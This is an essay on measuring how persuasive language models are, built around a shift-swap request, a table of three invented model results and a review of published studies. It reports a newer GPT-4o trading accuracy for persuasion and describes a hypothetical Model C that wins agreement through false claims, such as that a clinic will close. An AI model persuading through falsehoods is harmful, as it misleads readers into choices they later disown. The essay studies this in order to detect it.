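A score that measured only persuasive effect would reward a model for lying successfully. The Levers study compared two versions of GPT-4o and found that the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. In some openly available models, though, training on examples of persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing persuasiveness. The company therefore needs both numbers, and averaging them would hide which one had changed.

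The assessment also can't rely on readers to notice false claims. In the contests with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. In the shift-swap test, checkers can compare each message with the brief. They count a statement as false if it contradicts the facts in the brief or invents new ones, such as a sick mother.

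A message can mislead without containing a false statement, and coders find it hard to agree on such cases. Checking for later endorsement can detect some of them. A week after the experiment, the company shows readers the full brief and asks those who said yes whether they stand by their answer. A reader who learns that the writer only wanted to go to lunch may feel misled, even though the message never mentioned an emergency.

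Hackenburg and colleagues measured persistence by asking people to rate the same policies again months later. A belief can last that long because nobody has corrected the false claim behind it, so persistence is poor evidence that a fully informed reader would endorse the belief.

The company should calculate endorsement as a share of everyone assigned to a writer. If it looked only at people who had said yes, it would be comparing different kinds of people, because a pushy message may win over reluctant readers whom a gentle one wouldn't. The measure is still imperfect, because some readers will stand by their answer to seem consistent. Others will object to any message once they know a machine wrote it, so the company shouldn't reveal the writer until they have answered.

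### Three invented results

Suppose the company tests three models, A, B and C. The table shows results for their length-matched messages. Each effect is the difference from the bare request, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way.

| | Bare request | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with an offer | 0% | 42% | 84% | 46% | 31% |
| Panel rates message "about right" | 55% | 71% | 48% | 86% | 74% |
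| Effect on agreement (points) | | +3.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +6.2 |
| Readers' rating of the writer (0–100) | 58 | 66 | 57 | 71 | 67 |
| Messages with a false claim | 0% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 47% |
| Readers who say yes | 40% | 43% | 40% | 41% | 47% |
| Readers who say yes and stand by it | 35% | 37% | 34% | 36% | 22% |

Model A offers January shifts to colleagues who are leaving about as often as to those who are staying. An assessment that only counted strategies would not show this, and might rank the model first because it makes the most offers. Suppose that its messages do 2.6 points better than the bare request among readers who are staying and 3.4 points worse among those who are leaving. The model then uses the strategy whether or not it suits the reader, and a longer list of strategies wouldn't help. To confirm that the offers cause the worse result, the company could delete them from the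 messages to leavers and randomly assign new readers to the original or edited versions.

The panel likes Model B's messages best, but the messages hardly change what readers say they will do. Given the margin of error, the gain over the bare request is between −1.1 and 2.1 points, so a gain of 2.3 points is unlikely. Perhaps most people decide based on whether they are free on Saturday, and wording makes little difference. The company might still choose Model B because readers think better of the writer than they do after a bare request, and someone who asks for swaps several times a year has good reason to care about that.

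Model C's messages have the largest effect. They get seven more people in 100 to say yes than the bare request does, but 13 fewer to say yes and stand by it. Nearly half of the messages contain a false claim, typically that the clinic will have to close. These claims may not fully explain the effect, because the model might use them mainly where readers are easier to persuade. The company could have an editor correct each false claim without changing the message's length, then test both versions on new readers. If the corrected messages beat the bare request by only 2.1 percentage points, the false claims account for about two-thirds of the effect.

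False claims didn't appear to drive persuasion in the Levers study, but they easily could here. A short request has room for only one or two reasons, and the true consequence, ten appointments moved to Monday, isn't very alarming.

### Comparison with common practice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and people, with 17,422 participants from seven studies. It found no overall difference in persuasiveness (g = 0.02), but the results varied a lot. The type of model, the subject, and whether participants had a conversation or read a single message together explained most of that variation, although seven studies are too few to be confident about this.

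Ten of the 12 comparisons measured attitudes, two of them through ratings of how effective a message seemed. Of the other two, one measured what people intended to do and one measured what they did. Only three comparisons had at least 2,400 participants, enough for two arms of 1,200. The smallest had 300. If those participants were split equally between two groups and their ratings had a standard deviation of 20, the comparison could have reliably detected only differences of about 6.5 points or more.

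Wardle (2026) observes that research on using models to counter false beliefs has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude, which can't show whether people would endorse the change later. An older weakness is failing to treat messages as a random sample. Brashers and Jackson reviewed 24 years of articles in one communication journal and found that fewer studies relied on a single message by the end of that period, but researchers who used several messages still rarely accounted for the differences between them.

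Many researchers don't use human readers. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, describes 30 fully automated methods from 27 papers and notes that studies with people are slow, costly and ethically constrained. A model audience could help the company discard weak prompts before it pays any readers, but it couldn't replace the 5,280 human readers. Automated studies also differ in how they handle refusals, and Dementaviciute and colleagues found that five of the seven academic studies whose methods they adapted didn't mention refusals.

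Like most of this work, the shift-swap design has the weakness that readers only say whether they would take the Saturday shift, and none of them has to work it. After removing every message that contains a false claim, the company could run a trial with consenting users and record who turns up for the shift. It would also need to test the model on other tasks before describing it as persuasive in general. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend testing several tasks that match the risk in question. A model may behave quite differently when selling insurance than when politely asking for a day off.
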